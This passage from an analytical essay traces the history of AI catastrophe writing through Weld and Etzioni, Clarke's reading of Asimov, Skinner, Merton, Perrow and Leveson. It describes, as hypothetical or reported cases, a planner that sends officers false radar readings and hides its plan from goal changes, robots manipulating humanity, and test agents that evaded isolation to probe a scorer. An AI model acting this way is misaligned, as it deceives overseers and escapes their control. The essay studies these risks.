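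"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)", a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, gives two small but clear examples of the specification problem. A construction robot told to fill a pothole repairs the road but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent told to reduce disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that have no backup. Both machines achieve the goal exactly as stated, without malfunctioning.

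Weld and Etzioni worked on planners, programs that find a sequence of actions leading to a goal. They added two kinds of constraint to the goal. They chose these over a numerical ranking of all possible states of the world, which would let the planner choose the least harmful plan but, in the worst case, require it to examine every plan.

They called the stricter one "dont-disturb". Let C be a condition that the user cares about, W0 the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and Wj the state after its jth action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j and every object to which C could apply:

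if C is true of the object in W0, then C is true of it in Wj

For example, C might require that a file either has a backup on tape or still exists on the disk. The agent has to avoid creating new violations but does not have to repair those that existed before it started, so no set of these constraints can contradict itself.

The other constraint, "restore", applies only to the final state. An agent may decompress a file to read it, as long as it compresses the file afterwards. The agent must refuse an order that it can carry out only by violating dont-disturb, but an order takes precedence over restore.

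Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint. If any conflict, it has four options. It can ignore an effect that was already true at the start, avoid the circumstances in which the action has that effect, use another action to keep the condition true, or reject the action. When it considers deleting a paper with no backup, the first two options fail, because the paper exists at the start and deletion always removes it. The planner must therefore copy the paper to tape first or find another way to free up space.

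This is a real technical contribution to a problem that Yudkowsky later placed at the centre of AI risk, but it has serious limits, and Weld and Etzioni listed several of them. The agent must have complete and correct information about the initial state of the world, nothing else may change that world while it acts, and every action must have predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni also doubted whether such constraints were the right way to represent harm. Users still have to write the constraints themselves, and anything they forget is unprotected, so part of the specification problem remains.

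The worst harms the paper describes are lost documents and a dangerous road, and its main concern is that society will reject autonomous agents unless somebody makes them safe. It does not discuss agents more intelligent than their users, or harm on a global scale. It therefore does not contradict Yudkowsky's claim that the technical literature contained virtually no discussion of global catastrophic risk from AI. It does contradict a broader reading of that claim, that AI researchers had not studied harmful obedience at all.

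Among their open questions, Weld and Etzioni also asked how the safety of agents related to software safety in general, and cited a 1986 survey by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson. A reader who followed that reference would have found a body of engineering work that a search for "artificial intelligence" could easily miss.

### Clarke on Asimov's laws

A few months earlier, Roger Clarke, an Australian information technology consultant, had come closer to the idea of an AI catastrophe. His two-part article, *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke 1993), appeared in the December 1993 and January 1994 issues of *IEEE Computer*. In it, he used Asimov's stories as thought experiments to examine whether designers could reliably control partly autonomous machines with a set of rules.

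Much of the first part is about what words mean. In one story, a person tells a robot to pull a bar "firmly", and the robot, far stronger than any human, bends the bar and ruins an experiment. A designer could also give a robot such a narrow definition of "human" that the law against harming humans would not protect some people. In another story, an order to approach a danger exactly balances the robot's instinct to protect itself, so the robot keeps moving in a circle.

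Clarke also discussed how people might lose control of robots. They may hand a task over to a robot and be unable to take it back, because the first law entitles the robot to disobey orders it thinks would cause harm. In one of the stories, a robot keeps people out of a control room because it can hold an energy beam steadier than they can. Apart from the stories, Clarke argued that most of a machine's values will be implicit and scattered throughout the system, so a future society might find it hard to change the values of the robots it inherited.

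The second part deals with humanity as a whole. In 1985, Asimov added a "zeroth law", which overrides the other three and forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm. In the novels, the robots adopt this law themselves because they think they can deal with humanity's problems better than anyone else. They begin to manipulate people for their own good, and human society becomes comfortable and stagnant. Clarke added that the robots come to define "human" to include themselves, and ultimately only themselves. He described the result as a robot takeover that needs no force.

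This passage connects AI, a faulty objective and a global outcome, and it appeared in a widely read computing magazine twelve years before Yudkowsky's draft. The outcome counts as a catastrophe only if permanent loss of control is a grave enough harm when nobody dies. But Clarke was summarising novels. He noted that Asimov did not present the takeover as inevitable, and admitted that the discussion had become increasingly speculative. Most of the rest of the article is practical advice for people who design and manage computer systems, such as consulting the people a system will affect, deciding in advance who is legally responsible for harm, and revising professional codes of ethics.

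Clarke concluded that no set of rules could reliably constrain the behaviour of robots. Asimov's stories alone can't support so general a conclusion, because their plots depend on the laws being ambiguous. Clarke's attempt to repair the laws is better evidence. He drafted an extended set, including a law against helping to build any robot not subject to the same laws, and found that each addition made the system more complicated and created new problems. This is a reason to doubt that designers could fix a bad set of rules just by adding more, but Clarke did not argue that the remaining errors would be catastrophic.

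It is also uncertain whether Yudkowsky missed either work. He wrote that the papers he had found shared only one major reference, Asimov's three laws. Clarke's article fits this description well, since it is non-technical and almost entirely about Asimov. Yudkowsky may have read it and reasonably decided that it was not a major work. This explanation fits Weld and Etzioni's paper less well because the paper is technical, but he could have set it aside because the harms it discusses are local. Neither work is strong evidence that his search failed within computing, so the case that his search was too narrow depends mainly on what people in other fields had written.

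## The case that the question misreads earlier writers

Some historians of ideas would dispute that a paper from 1975 either deals with AI catastrophe or doesn't, an assumption made by anyone who searches other fields for writing on the subject. Researchers put the subject together mostly after 2000, and an engineer in 1975 had probably never thought of it as a subject at all. Depending on how searchers classify his paper, they may credit him with a contribution he never meant to make or blame him for missing something he wasn't looking for.

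If this objection is right, Yudkowsky and his critics both made the mistake of judging older authors by a standard those authors did not have.

### A medieval writer on the separation of powers

The best-known version of this objection is in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* by the Cambridge historian Quentin Skinner (1969), who attacked historians of political thought for reading the classics as answers to a fixed list of timeless questions. The essay was very influential, and Times Higher Education's *How do we find out what he meant?* gives Skinner nearly all the credit for ending that style of history.

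One of Skinner's examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer whose *Defender of the Peace* compares the executive role of a ruler with the legislative role of the people. Modern readers know the doctrine that political freedom requires separating executive and legislative power, so they easily take the passage for an early version of it. Scholars argued about whether Marsilius had founded the doctrine. Skinner says it grew out of a suggestion that historians first made about two centuries after Marsilius died, that the Roman Republic became an Empire because too much power had passed to a single authority. Marsilius took his remarks from Aristotle's *Politics*, and they don't concern political freedom.

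Some scholars had already rejected the claim. Lewis (1963), in *The ‘Positivism’ of Marsiglio of Padua*, wrote that it had "evaporated on closer inspection", along with claims that Marsilius anticipated modern democracy and the separation of church and state. Skinner agreed with their conclusion but complained that they had argued only from the text's contents. He thought they should have objected to the question, because Marsilius could not have meant to join a debate whose terms did not yet exist.

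This rests on the principle that "failing presupposes trying". We can say that an author failed to do something only if he intended to do it, or at least could have. Skinner applied the same test to praise. Historians had said that John Locke's theory of signs anticipated George Berkeley's metaphysics, and Skinner dismissed the remark as meaningless because Locke can hardly have intended to anticipate Berkeley.

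### Four ways to misread an old text

In *Quentin Skinner and His Critics*, Asard lists the four kinds of error that Skinner called "mythologies". A history of writing on AI catastrophe could easily contain all four.

A historian falls into the mythology of doctrines by expecting every important author to have a view on some topic and mistaking a few incidental remarks for that view. Muehlhauser's timeline comes close to this by including passages from von Neumann's lectures on automata that don't mention any danger. The mythology of coherence is the mistake of making a system out of remarks that never formed one. Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines at intervals from 1959 to 1982, in very different moods, and a historian who combines these passages may produce a theory of AI risk that Good never held.

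The mythology of parochialism is the mistake of inferring influence from a chance resemblance. Good and Vinge both described a machine that gets its way by giving people advice, but that similarity alone is not evidence that Vinge took the idea from Good. In the mythology of prolepsis, the historian confuses what a work later came to mean with what its author was trying to do. This is the mistake most likely to be made by Yudkowsky's critics, who want to show that older work matters to a subject that came later.

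Asard allows that it may be legitimate to call Locke a founder of liberalism, as long as nobody presents this as Locke's intention. A historian may therefore say that an engineering paper turned out to matter for AI safety, even if its author would have found the claim baffling, because the claim is about the paper's later importance.

### What an author was doing

Skinner also proposed a method based on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that to say something is to do something, such as warn, promise or mock. Two people can use the same words, with the same literal meaning, to do different things. Skinner argued that a historian should first work out what an author could have been doing with those words, at that time and for that audience, and then use other writing of the period to decide which of these the author was doing.

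Asard gives an example from Skinner's later work. Machiavelli advised princes to learn when not to be virtuous. Many writers of his time produced advice books for princes, which by convention recommended virtue. Machiavelli was attacking that convention, but a reader can't discover this from *The Prince* alone and would see only cynical advice.

The method raises doubts about how seriously some early warnings about machines were meant. Butler's call in 1863 to destroy every machine may have been satire. Turing called his radio talk "heretical", so he may partly have wanted to provoke his listeners. Good's prediction that an American and a Russian machine would hold a summit looks like a joke. Skinner warned that classic texts may contain many jokes that later readers miss.

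The comparison with Marsilius is limited, however. He could not have joined the debate on the separation of powers because it did not yet exist, but anyone who wrote about computers after 1959 could in principle have read Good's first warning and meant to add to it. Evidence can therefore show what these later writers intended. Good, Vinge and Turney plainly intended to write about the danger from machines more intelligent than people, so calling their work relevant does not misread them.

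Skinner's objection applies more strongly to the works that Yudkowsky's critics need most. Specialists in industrial accidents or missile warning systems wrote for a different audience and argued against different opponents, and a reader who knows only the later writing on AI catastrophe will tend to overlook both.

Skinner's practice was also less strict than his essay. In 1969 he argued that an idea has no history of its own, only a history of the people who used it for various purposes. Yet Asard reports that one of Skinner's aims in *The Foundations of Modern Political Thought* was to show how the modern concept of the state took shape. Other scholars are still arguing about the theory. *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism* is a critique of the version he published in 2002, and Blau's *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas and Beyond* collects thirteen chapters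 on the essay and its method, with a rejoinder by Skinner.

### Rediscovery, anticipation and adumbration

The sociologist Robert Merton was more willing than Skinner to compare old ideas with new ones. He studied "multiples", discoveries that several people make independently. Merton (1963) noted that scholars had also repeatedly rediscovered that multiples exist, and added that the point was not to ask who had said so first.

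In the opening chapter of a later book, first published as an essay in 1967, Merton (1968), in *Social theory and social structure*, distinguished three degrees of resemblance between an older idea and a newer one:

- In a rediscovery, the two are the same in substance, or so close that either could do the work of the other.
- In an anticipation, they overlap, but the older author did not draw out the same implications.
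- In an adumbration, the older author only dimly foreshadowed the newer idea and followed up almost none of its implications.

Merton criticised the determined search for vague forerunners of every new idea, which he called "adumbrationism". Once somebody has stated an idea clearly, readers who know it can find hints of it almost anywhere. In the Greek myth, King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and then finds that he cannot eat. The story illustrates the specification problem well, but if it counts as early writing on AI catastrophe, so do hundreds of folk tales about badly worded wishes.

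The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead had made a similar point in a 1916 address, which Molinsky, in *Quotations in Context*, identifies as the source of the line "Everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it." The joke depends on the difference between saying something and seeing what follows from it, which is roughly the difference between an adumbration and a discovery.

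### One sentence in three versions

An invented example shows how to apply the three grades. Suppose that in 1961 an engineer writes an article for factory managers about automatic lathes, and that it contains this sentence:

"The machine does what you told it, not what you wanted."

The relevant comparison is the later idea that a machine far more intelligent than people could do global harm by successfully pursuing a flawed objective.

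On its own, the sentence only foreshadows later concern about AI catastrophe. The engineer has noticed that an order can differ from the intention behind it, but he is worried about spoiled metal. He doesn't discuss what would happen if the machine were smarter than its owner, and nothing in the article would lead a factory manager to wonder about that.

Now suppose the engineer goes on to write that a faster and stronger lathe will do more damage with the same mistaken order, and that better workmanship won't help because the lathe is already working perfectly. This is an anticipation because it contains the main argument, even though the engineer hasn't applied it to intelligent machines and is thinking only of damage inside the factory.

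In a third version, he adds that a machine cleverer than any human would carry out the mistaken order despite everything people did to stop it, and that humanity might not survive. If Bostrom and Yudkowsky had never read the article, their later work would be a rediscovery of this point.

The second version adds only two sentences to the first, and a modern reader who already knows the argument will tend to supply them without noticing. The best precaution is to grade only what the engineer wrote and treat the steps he left out as missing.

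Skinner's method also implies that even the first version has no fixed meaning outside its setting. In a manual, the sentence is an instruction to programmers to check their work, and may also be meant to reassure them that the machine is sound. A salesman might use it to blame a customer for a fault. In a humorous column, it could be about clerks. Only some of these people would be warning anyone, and none would be warning about human extinction.

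Skinner would probably have rejected the grading, because he described the search for anticipations as a form of "non-history". This seems too strict. The word "anticipation" can describe a relation between two arguments, whatever the older author intended, and a reader can check that relation by setting out the premises and conclusions of each. Skinner's criticism does apply to a historian who infers from the relation that the engineer was already worrying about AI.

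### What a searcher in 2006 needed

The main reply to these objections is that Yudkowsky was not writing a history. A scholar looking for sources in 2006 needed arguments, methods and evidence he could use, and it made little difference whether earlier writers shared his purpose. Similarly, engineers use mathematics developed for other reasons, and they are not accused of misreading it.

Weld and Etzioni's planner, for example, would protect any condition that a user listed, whatever danger the user had in mind. A reader thinking of a more powerful machine could see from the paper's stated assumptions where the method would stop working, and could have learned a good deal from the paper without pretending that it was about superintelligence.

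Skinner was sceptical about borrowing of this kind. He wrote that we can learn from Plato only if Plato's answer applies to our own time and culture, not merely because his question resembles ours at a very abstract level. Skinner doubted that the classics could meet this condition, and concluded that we must do our own thinking. But his examples come from political philosophy, where an answer may depend on institutions that have since disappeared. The conclusion of a technical argument still holds for a new machine if the premises do.

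Technical authors do leave some premises unstated, though, and readers need some knowledge of their purposes to find them. Suppose an engineer recommends that an operator always stand ready to cut the power. This is good advice for a lathe, but it assumes that the machine will not try to influence the operator, an assumption Good attacked. In a factory, the assumption is too obvious to write down. A reader who applies the rule elsewhere without asking what kind of machine the engineer meant will adopt the assumption too.

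What an author meant is therefore a separate question from what a later reader could have used, even though answering the first often helps with the second. Asard reports that Skinner himself came to make a similar distinction, between what a work means to its reader and what its author meant by it. Lukasiewicz, for example, meant to write about machines that might make humanity redundant, but he left a later researcher almost nothing to work with. Weld and Etzioni weren't thinking about that subject, yet they left the same researcher a working method.

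Merton's grades help mainly in judging how useful an earlier text is to a searcher. An adumbration is nearly useless, because only someone who already has the idea can recognise it, but an anticipation can save the searcher years of work even if its author was thinking about a different subject, such as lathes.

Yudkowsky's statement combines the two questions. His remark about the technical literature describes what authors had discussed, so an engineering paper on some other danger can't refute it, however useful the paper might have been to him. But readers usually draw a larger conclusion from his statement, that the field had to start almost from nothing. A single such engineering paper would count against that conclusion if it contained enough of the argument.

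## Whether writing on unreliable automation counts as writing on AI catastrophe

Before 2008, engineers and sociologists wrote a great deal about automated systems that failed, including some that could have killed millions of people. Yudkowsky's search missed a large literature if this work counts as writing on AI catastrophe, but may have missed very little if it doesn't. People who agree on what was published and when can therefore still disagree about whether the literature was sparse.

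### Four tests

A work is about AI catastrophe in the fullest sense if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

1. Is the system AI?
2. Does the harm come from the objective it pursues and not from a breakdown?
3. Is the harm global?
4. Does the author join all three?

Without the question about AI, a book on oil companies and climate change would qualify, because companies pursue profit and the harm is global. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) compares a future AI industry to the fossil fuel industry, which people built but now find very hard to shut down or even regulate. The comparison is useful, but a history of oil is still not a work on AI.

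The answer should depend on the machine an author describes, since many older authors never used the term "artificial intelligence", and on how broadly one defines AI. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) count any collection of "automated decision-making units", which would include a missile-warning computer and arguably a thermostat. A narrower definition requires a machine that learns, plans or reasons. Neither definition requires superintelligence. Critch and Krueger point out that a virus can kill its host without being more intelligent than the host, because it only has to overwhelm the immune system.

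The question about the objective is whether a machine does harm by working or by failing. It is the most disputed of the four questions, and most of the disagreement about accident research depends on it.

The question about scale excludes a steamroller left on a highway, even if it clearly illustrates a badly specified goal. Critch and Krueger set a higher threshold, human extinction, because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad. That threshold is too high for older works, which seldom specify whether anyone would survive.

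The last question is needed because a book could discuss thinking machines, misunderstood orders and nuclear war in separate chapters without suggesting that a thinking machine might start a nuclear war by following a misunderstood order. A reader who connects the three is adding an argument that isn't in the book.

This requirement can exclude relevant work, because researchers often have good reasons not to spell out the connection. Critch and Krueger observe that most work relevant to human survival also applies to smaller problems, and that authors tend to explain it through those problems because they are more concrete. In 2020 they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length, although they reviewed five AI safety agendas published since 2014, including one called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. If a reader applying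 this requirement could find almost nothing even then, finding little from before 2008 is weaker evidence that nobody was working on the problem.

### The argument for leaving breakdowns out

Better engineering fixes a failed chip or a bug, but it makes a capable machine with the wrong objective more dangerous, as the comparison with steam boilers showed.

Inspection may not help either, because it may make an AI system's faults harder to see, which isn't a problem when an engineer inspects a boiler. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on the risks of AI, describes an experiment in which people gave AI systems feedback on their answers. The systems became better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

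Critch and Krueger accept that solutions to present-day safety problems may also work for more powerful systems, but warn that solutions that don't could create "a false sense of security". A large literature on preventing breakdowns may therefore contain nothing about machines that succeed at the wrong task.

This is a strong argument about the remedies for breakdowns. It excludes the older literature only if that literature is mainly about breakdowns.

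### The argument for including them

Writing on unreliable automation doesn't count as writing on AI catastrophe merely because both concern things that can kill people. Nobody counts books on shipwrecks as writing on murder, though people die in both. Computers in nuclear warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening, and a war started by such a false alarm would kill people just as a hostile machine would. Hardly anyone denies that false alarms matter for this reason.

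Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, offer a better argument for drawing the boundary widely. They compare three ways of defining AI safety: as research aimed at reducing any harm from AI, research on catastrophes from future systems, or a branch of safety engineering. They prefer the first, partly because a field's boundaries influence what researchers read and which experts governments consult. If accident research lies outside the boundary, people who build AI may never learn from it.

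That is a good reason to read accident research today, but it doesn't show what an engineer was writing about in 1975. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's preferred definition covers only research aimed at harm from AI, so it would still exclude an engineer who was thinking about chemical plants. Defining the field by the methods of safety engineering would include his methods, but they note that it would exclude theoretical work such as Bostrom's, which is an odd result for a history of AI catastrophe.

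Some of those methods do carry over. Safety engineers use fault trees, which start from an outcome to avoid and branch into all the ways it could come about. Critch and Russell use the same principle to classify harm to whole societies from AI. They replace the engineer's typical question, whether each part is working correctly, with questions about whether a single group was responsible for the technology, what effects it expected and whether it intended harm. The method was useful to them only after this change, so an older fault tree for a power station would have given them the technique but no argument about AI.

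The best argument for including this writing is that many so-called failures are programs correctly following a bad specification. A program can meet every written requirement and still injure people, which is why the engineer Nancy Leveson insisted that reliability and safety are different properties. Such work is about machines that cause harm while working as specified, so the argument for excluding writing about breakdowns doesn't apply to it.

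### Collapse without a superintelligence

People who exclude accident research usually have in mind one powerful machine with one wrong goal. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt, vast event that wipes out humanity or irreversibly damages its prospects. Bostrom's paperclip factory is the usual example.

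Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society. Eventually a shock that a healthier society could have absorbed sets off a collapse from which people can't recover. In her account, a small disturbance spreads through connected systems, and its effects reinforce each other until they push the whole past a threshold. Her examples of the initial disturbance include a software bug in one AI model, corrupted data and a misspecified model. On this view, a study of ordinary bugs may describe how a catastrophe begins.

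Her illustration, set in 2040, has no superintelligence in it. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake recordings have ruined public debate, and criminals can break into household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

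This is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for any step. Much of the malice in it also comes from people, who spread the propaganda, design the pathogens and misuse the surveillance. The thought experiment is therefore better evidence that AI could contribute to a global disaster than that an AI's own objective could cause one.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly disruption from Covid-19 spread. This shows that a local crisis can become global, but not that people would be unable to recover from it. Whether they could recover matters little for classifying older works, because the test requires only global harm.

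Critch and Russell tell a story that fits the question about the objective better. Companies buy software that automates management and later most other jobs, and competitors that keep human staff fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing trade with each other until they can operate without anything from outside. Each pursues some mixture of profit, size and market share, which its software learned by imitating business leaders. Together the firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time people agree that the firms are harmful, society depends on them too heavily to shut them down easily.

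No machine in this story has broken down, and no single machine or company is responsible. Critch and Russell's real example, the "flash crash" of 2010, was much milder. Trading programs from many firms interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market in minutes, though people reversed the damage. The crash shows that harm can come from the combined objectives of several systems, even though it wasn't a catastrophe. An older work should not fail the test merely because its author described many machines.

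### Three false alarms

Three invented cases show how the tests work. In each, a computer helps defend a country that keeps nuclear missiles ready to fire, and its output convinces officers that an enemy has attacked. They launch the missiles, and the war kills people on every continent. An author describes these events and warns that they could happen.

In the first case, a chip fails at random, and a screen that should show no incoming missiles shows 200. The harm is global but comes from a breakdown, and the computer just counts and displays, so it is AI only on the widest definition. Engineers know how to guard against such faults by installing a second computer. If each computer gives a false reading on one day in 10,000 and the faults are independent, both will do so on the same day only once in 100 million days.

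In the second case, every chip works. The specification requires the program to report an attack whenever the radar tracks more than 50 objects above a certain speed. A satellite breaks up, the radar tracks 60 pieces, and the program reports an attack, as specified. A second computer with the same specification would produce the same report. A better radar would make matters worse, because it would pick up more of the pieces. Once somebody notices that the rule is wrong, they can change it, and nothing in the program will prevent the change.

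In the third case, the computer is an AI planner whose goal is to lose as few missiles on the ground as possible. It calculates that a launched missile can't be destroyed on the ground. Officers have to approve every launch, so it sends them false radar readings. The designers approved the goal but didn't think to forbid this way of achieving it. A second planner with the same goal would have the same reason to deceive the officers, and a more capable one would do it more convincingly. It might also hide its plan from anyone who wanted to change the goal, since a new goal would probably mean losing more missiles.

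The first case clearly fails. The third passes all four tests if the author makes the connection explicit. The second is harder to place, because making the computer more reliable doesn't help, but the computer isn't working against anyone either.

### Where the line blurs

"Objective" can mean two things, which makes the test harder to apply. The program in the second case applies a rule and doesn't look for ways to achieve anything. The case passes if any rule written by a designer counts as an objective, but fails if an objective requires a machine that chooses its own means. Weld and Etzioni's planner, which deletes files to free up disk space, passes either way because it searches for actions that will reach its goal.

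Another difficulty is that a breakdown in one part may reflect a bad specification of the whole system. The failed chip did not do what its makers intended, but whoever designed a warning system in which one chip could start a war had specified the system badly, even if every other part met its requirements. Critch and Krueger cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory implies that we should expect catastrophic failures in complex, tightly coupled systems. An author who studies the whole system in this way is writing about its design as well as its faulty parts.

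Training can also blur the line between manufacturing defects and wrong objectives. *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a badly specified goal from a goal that a system learns wrongly. In its example of the second, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This case belongs with wrong objectives, because better navigation would only take the agent to the wrong place more efficiently. One could still call it a manufacturing defect, since the researchers had specified the right goal.

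Some recent evidence also challenges the assumption that capable machines will fail by pursuing a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the inconsistent part, as when it chooses a different answer each time. The researchers called variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". In a made-up example, if the total error is 0.20 and variance accounts for 0.15 of it, error-incoherence is 75%.

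The researchers tested models on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. Even among answers to the same question, the longer half was more incoherent than the shorter half, so the trend was not only due to harder questions taking longer. In one family, larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers concluded that future AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

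If they are right, accident research is closer to the subject of AI catastrophe than the argument for excluding it implies. They also found that combining several attempts by the same model reduced error-incoherence, much as a second computer helps against a faulty chip. Bias, like the rule about 50 objects, produces the same mistake each time the calculation is repeated.

The evidence is limited, though, because much more capable models have since replaced the ones tested, and the main measurements require tasks with a known correct result. The measure is also based on results, so a system that pursued one wrong goal by a different route each time could look incoherent. And an error can be consistent without coming from a goal, as when a thermometer always reads ten degrees too high. Bias therefore doesn't correspond exactly to wrong objectives, or variance to breakdowns.

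In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around measures meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research organisation METR, that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. The case combines two kinds of failure, because containment failed, as in an ordinary accident, and the agents were pursuing an objective by means nobody had approved.

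### Strict, middle and broad definitions

Three definitions are useful here, because no single one suits every purpose. The strict definition requires a work to pass all four tests. The middle definition requires an argument that a machine can do harm by correctly pursuing a wrong objective or following a wrong specification, and the argument must still hold for a much more capable machine. The work doesn't have to mention AI or global harm. The broad definition includes any work on serious harm from automated systems, whatever the cause.

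| Work | Strict | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article on the failed chip | no | no | yes |
| Article on the rule about 50 objects | only if the program counts as AI and the rule as an objective | yes | yes |
| Article on the planner that deceives officers | yes | yes | yes |
| Turing's radio talk (1951) | no | no | yes |
| Good's lecture (1959) | yes | yes | yes |
| Versenyi's article (1974) | no | yes | yes |
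| Weld and Etzioni's paper (1994) | no | yes | yes |

Good's lecture is about something else, but a few sentences at the end meet the strict definition. The tests check a work's subject but not its length or quality, so a work can pass them without being a major one.

The strict definition is also narrower than Yudkowsky's wording. He wrote about the global catastrophic risks of AI and did not say that the harm had to come from the machine's objective. A technical paper arguing that a malfunctioning AI system could start a nuclear war would therefore count against his statement, even though it would have helped him little with the problem he cared about.

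The middle definition is close to what Merton called an anticipation. Surprisingly, it includes Weld and Etzioni's paper about deleted files and excludes Turing's warning that machines would take control. But Turing did not say what goals the machines would have, whereas Weld and Etzioni showed how a program can do damage while following its instructions, so a scholar in 2006 who wanted to know why a machine might do harm could have learned more from them. This definition is the fairest for deciding whether Yudkowsky had to start almost from nothing. It includes accident research only where an author argues that a machine can be dangerous while working as specified.

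Kasirzadeh provides the best reason to use the broad definition, because if small failures can add up to a collapse, no kind of failure is obviously irrelevant. The definition would catch nearly all the relevant writing, but most of what it caught would be irrelevant. It would include most of what engineers have written about testing safety-critical software, along with studies of factory robots and medical equipment. By this definition the literature before 2008 was enormous, but a reader could go through hundreds of these works without finding one about what would happen if a very capable machine did exactly what it was told.

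## Accident research and software safety

Most of what engineers wrote about dangerous machines before 2008 dealt with a particular industry or product, but a few authors asked more generally why complex and automated systems hurt people. The best known are the sociologist Charles Perrow, the engineer Nancy Leveson and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. All three had published their main arguments by 1995, so Yudkowsky could have read them.

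### Perrow on safeguards

Perrow (1984) argued in *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, not because they happen often. He developed this theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania.

These systems have two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other outside the intended sequence of work, sometimes in ways nobody planned. *When Accidents Are Normal*, an online essay, quotes Perrow's definition of tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". Trouble in one part therefore quickly reaches the next.

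Complexity and tight coupling are each manageable alone. A large university is complex, but somebody usually notices a timetable mistake before it does much harm. An assembly line is tightly coupled, but the workers know what will happen if one station stops. In a system with both, operators face events they don't understand and have no time to work them out.

The complexity is hard to test for because engineers can test every part separately and still miss a dangerous interaction between two of them. A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, which is 45 pairs for 10 parts and 4,950 for 100. Most of the pairs never affect each other, but engineers can't always tell in advance which ones will.

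Alarms and backups are parts too, so each one adds possible interactions. Perrow concluded that the usual precautions may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl in 1986, for example, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

In a made-up example, a plant has a 0.1% chance of a serious accident each year, and a new safeguard would prevent 90% of these accidents, cutting the yearly risk by 0.09 percentage points. If the safeguard's own unforeseen interactions add more risk than that, the plant becomes more dangerous. Engineers may be able to estimate the benefit from past records, but the added risk comes from interactions they haven't thought of. This is a good reason to distrust safeguards that complicate a system, though it doesn't show that safeguards usually do more harm than good.

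Perrow's claim that an accident can happen without any part being at fault also depends on what counts as a part. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, which applies his theory to aviation, points out that the interface between two components can count as a component too. An engineer who treats it as one may find something to redesign where Perrow would see only bad luck.

### Organisations with few accidents

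The main objection to Perrow came from researchers who studied organisations that did dangerous work but rarely had serious accidents, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers. Their view became known as high-reliability theory. They gave much of the credit for the good record to backups, meaning people and equipment that could cover for each other. They also credited leaders who put safety first, constant training, and junior staff with the authority to act on a problem they saw.

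PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for health care workers, shows a wide disagreement between Perrow's theory and high-reliability theory. In Perrow's theory, complexity and tight coupling make a major accident more probable over time, whatever people do to increase safety. According to high-reliability theory, safety depends mostly on what people do.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of dangerous incidents and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to favour high-reliability theory. He also thought that organisations learn badly from such incidents, because people who might be blamed have a reason to play them down.

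But a near miss doesn't settle the dispute, because Perrow's supporters can cite it as evidence that the system nearly failed, and his opponents as evidence that the safeguards worked. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, since it predicts that an accident will happen but not when. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* rejects both theories and describes Perrow's as "unnecessarily pessimistic" about what people can do. It recommends an approach based on system safety, the engineering discipline that treats freedom from accidents as a property of the whole system, including its people. Leveson applied this discipline to software.

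### Leveson on reliable software that isn't safe

Leveson's survey *Software Safety: Why, What, and How* appeared in 1986, and her textbook *Safeware* in 1995. Her central point is that reliable software can still be unsafe.

Leveson's lecture notes, *Software System Safety* (2004), include a diagram of a chemical reactor under the heading "Accident with No Component Failures". A computer controls the catalyst, which speeds up the reaction, and the water that cools it. Suppose the specification says, as a precaution, that if anything goes wrong the computer must sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they are until somebody has investigated. If a sensor reports low oil in a gearbox just after the catalyst has gone in and just before the computer is due to increase the flow of water, the computer sounds the alarm and leaves the water at a trickle, as specified, and the reactor overheats.

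The sensor, the computer and the valves all worked. More testing would probably not have prevented the accident, because testers check whether a program meets its requirements, and this one did. To prevent it, somebody had to notice that the requirement was wrong. In the same notes, Leveson attributed such accidents to interactive complexity and tight coupling, and said computers make the problem worse. She therefore accepted much of Perrow's diagnosis, though she thought engineers could do more about it.

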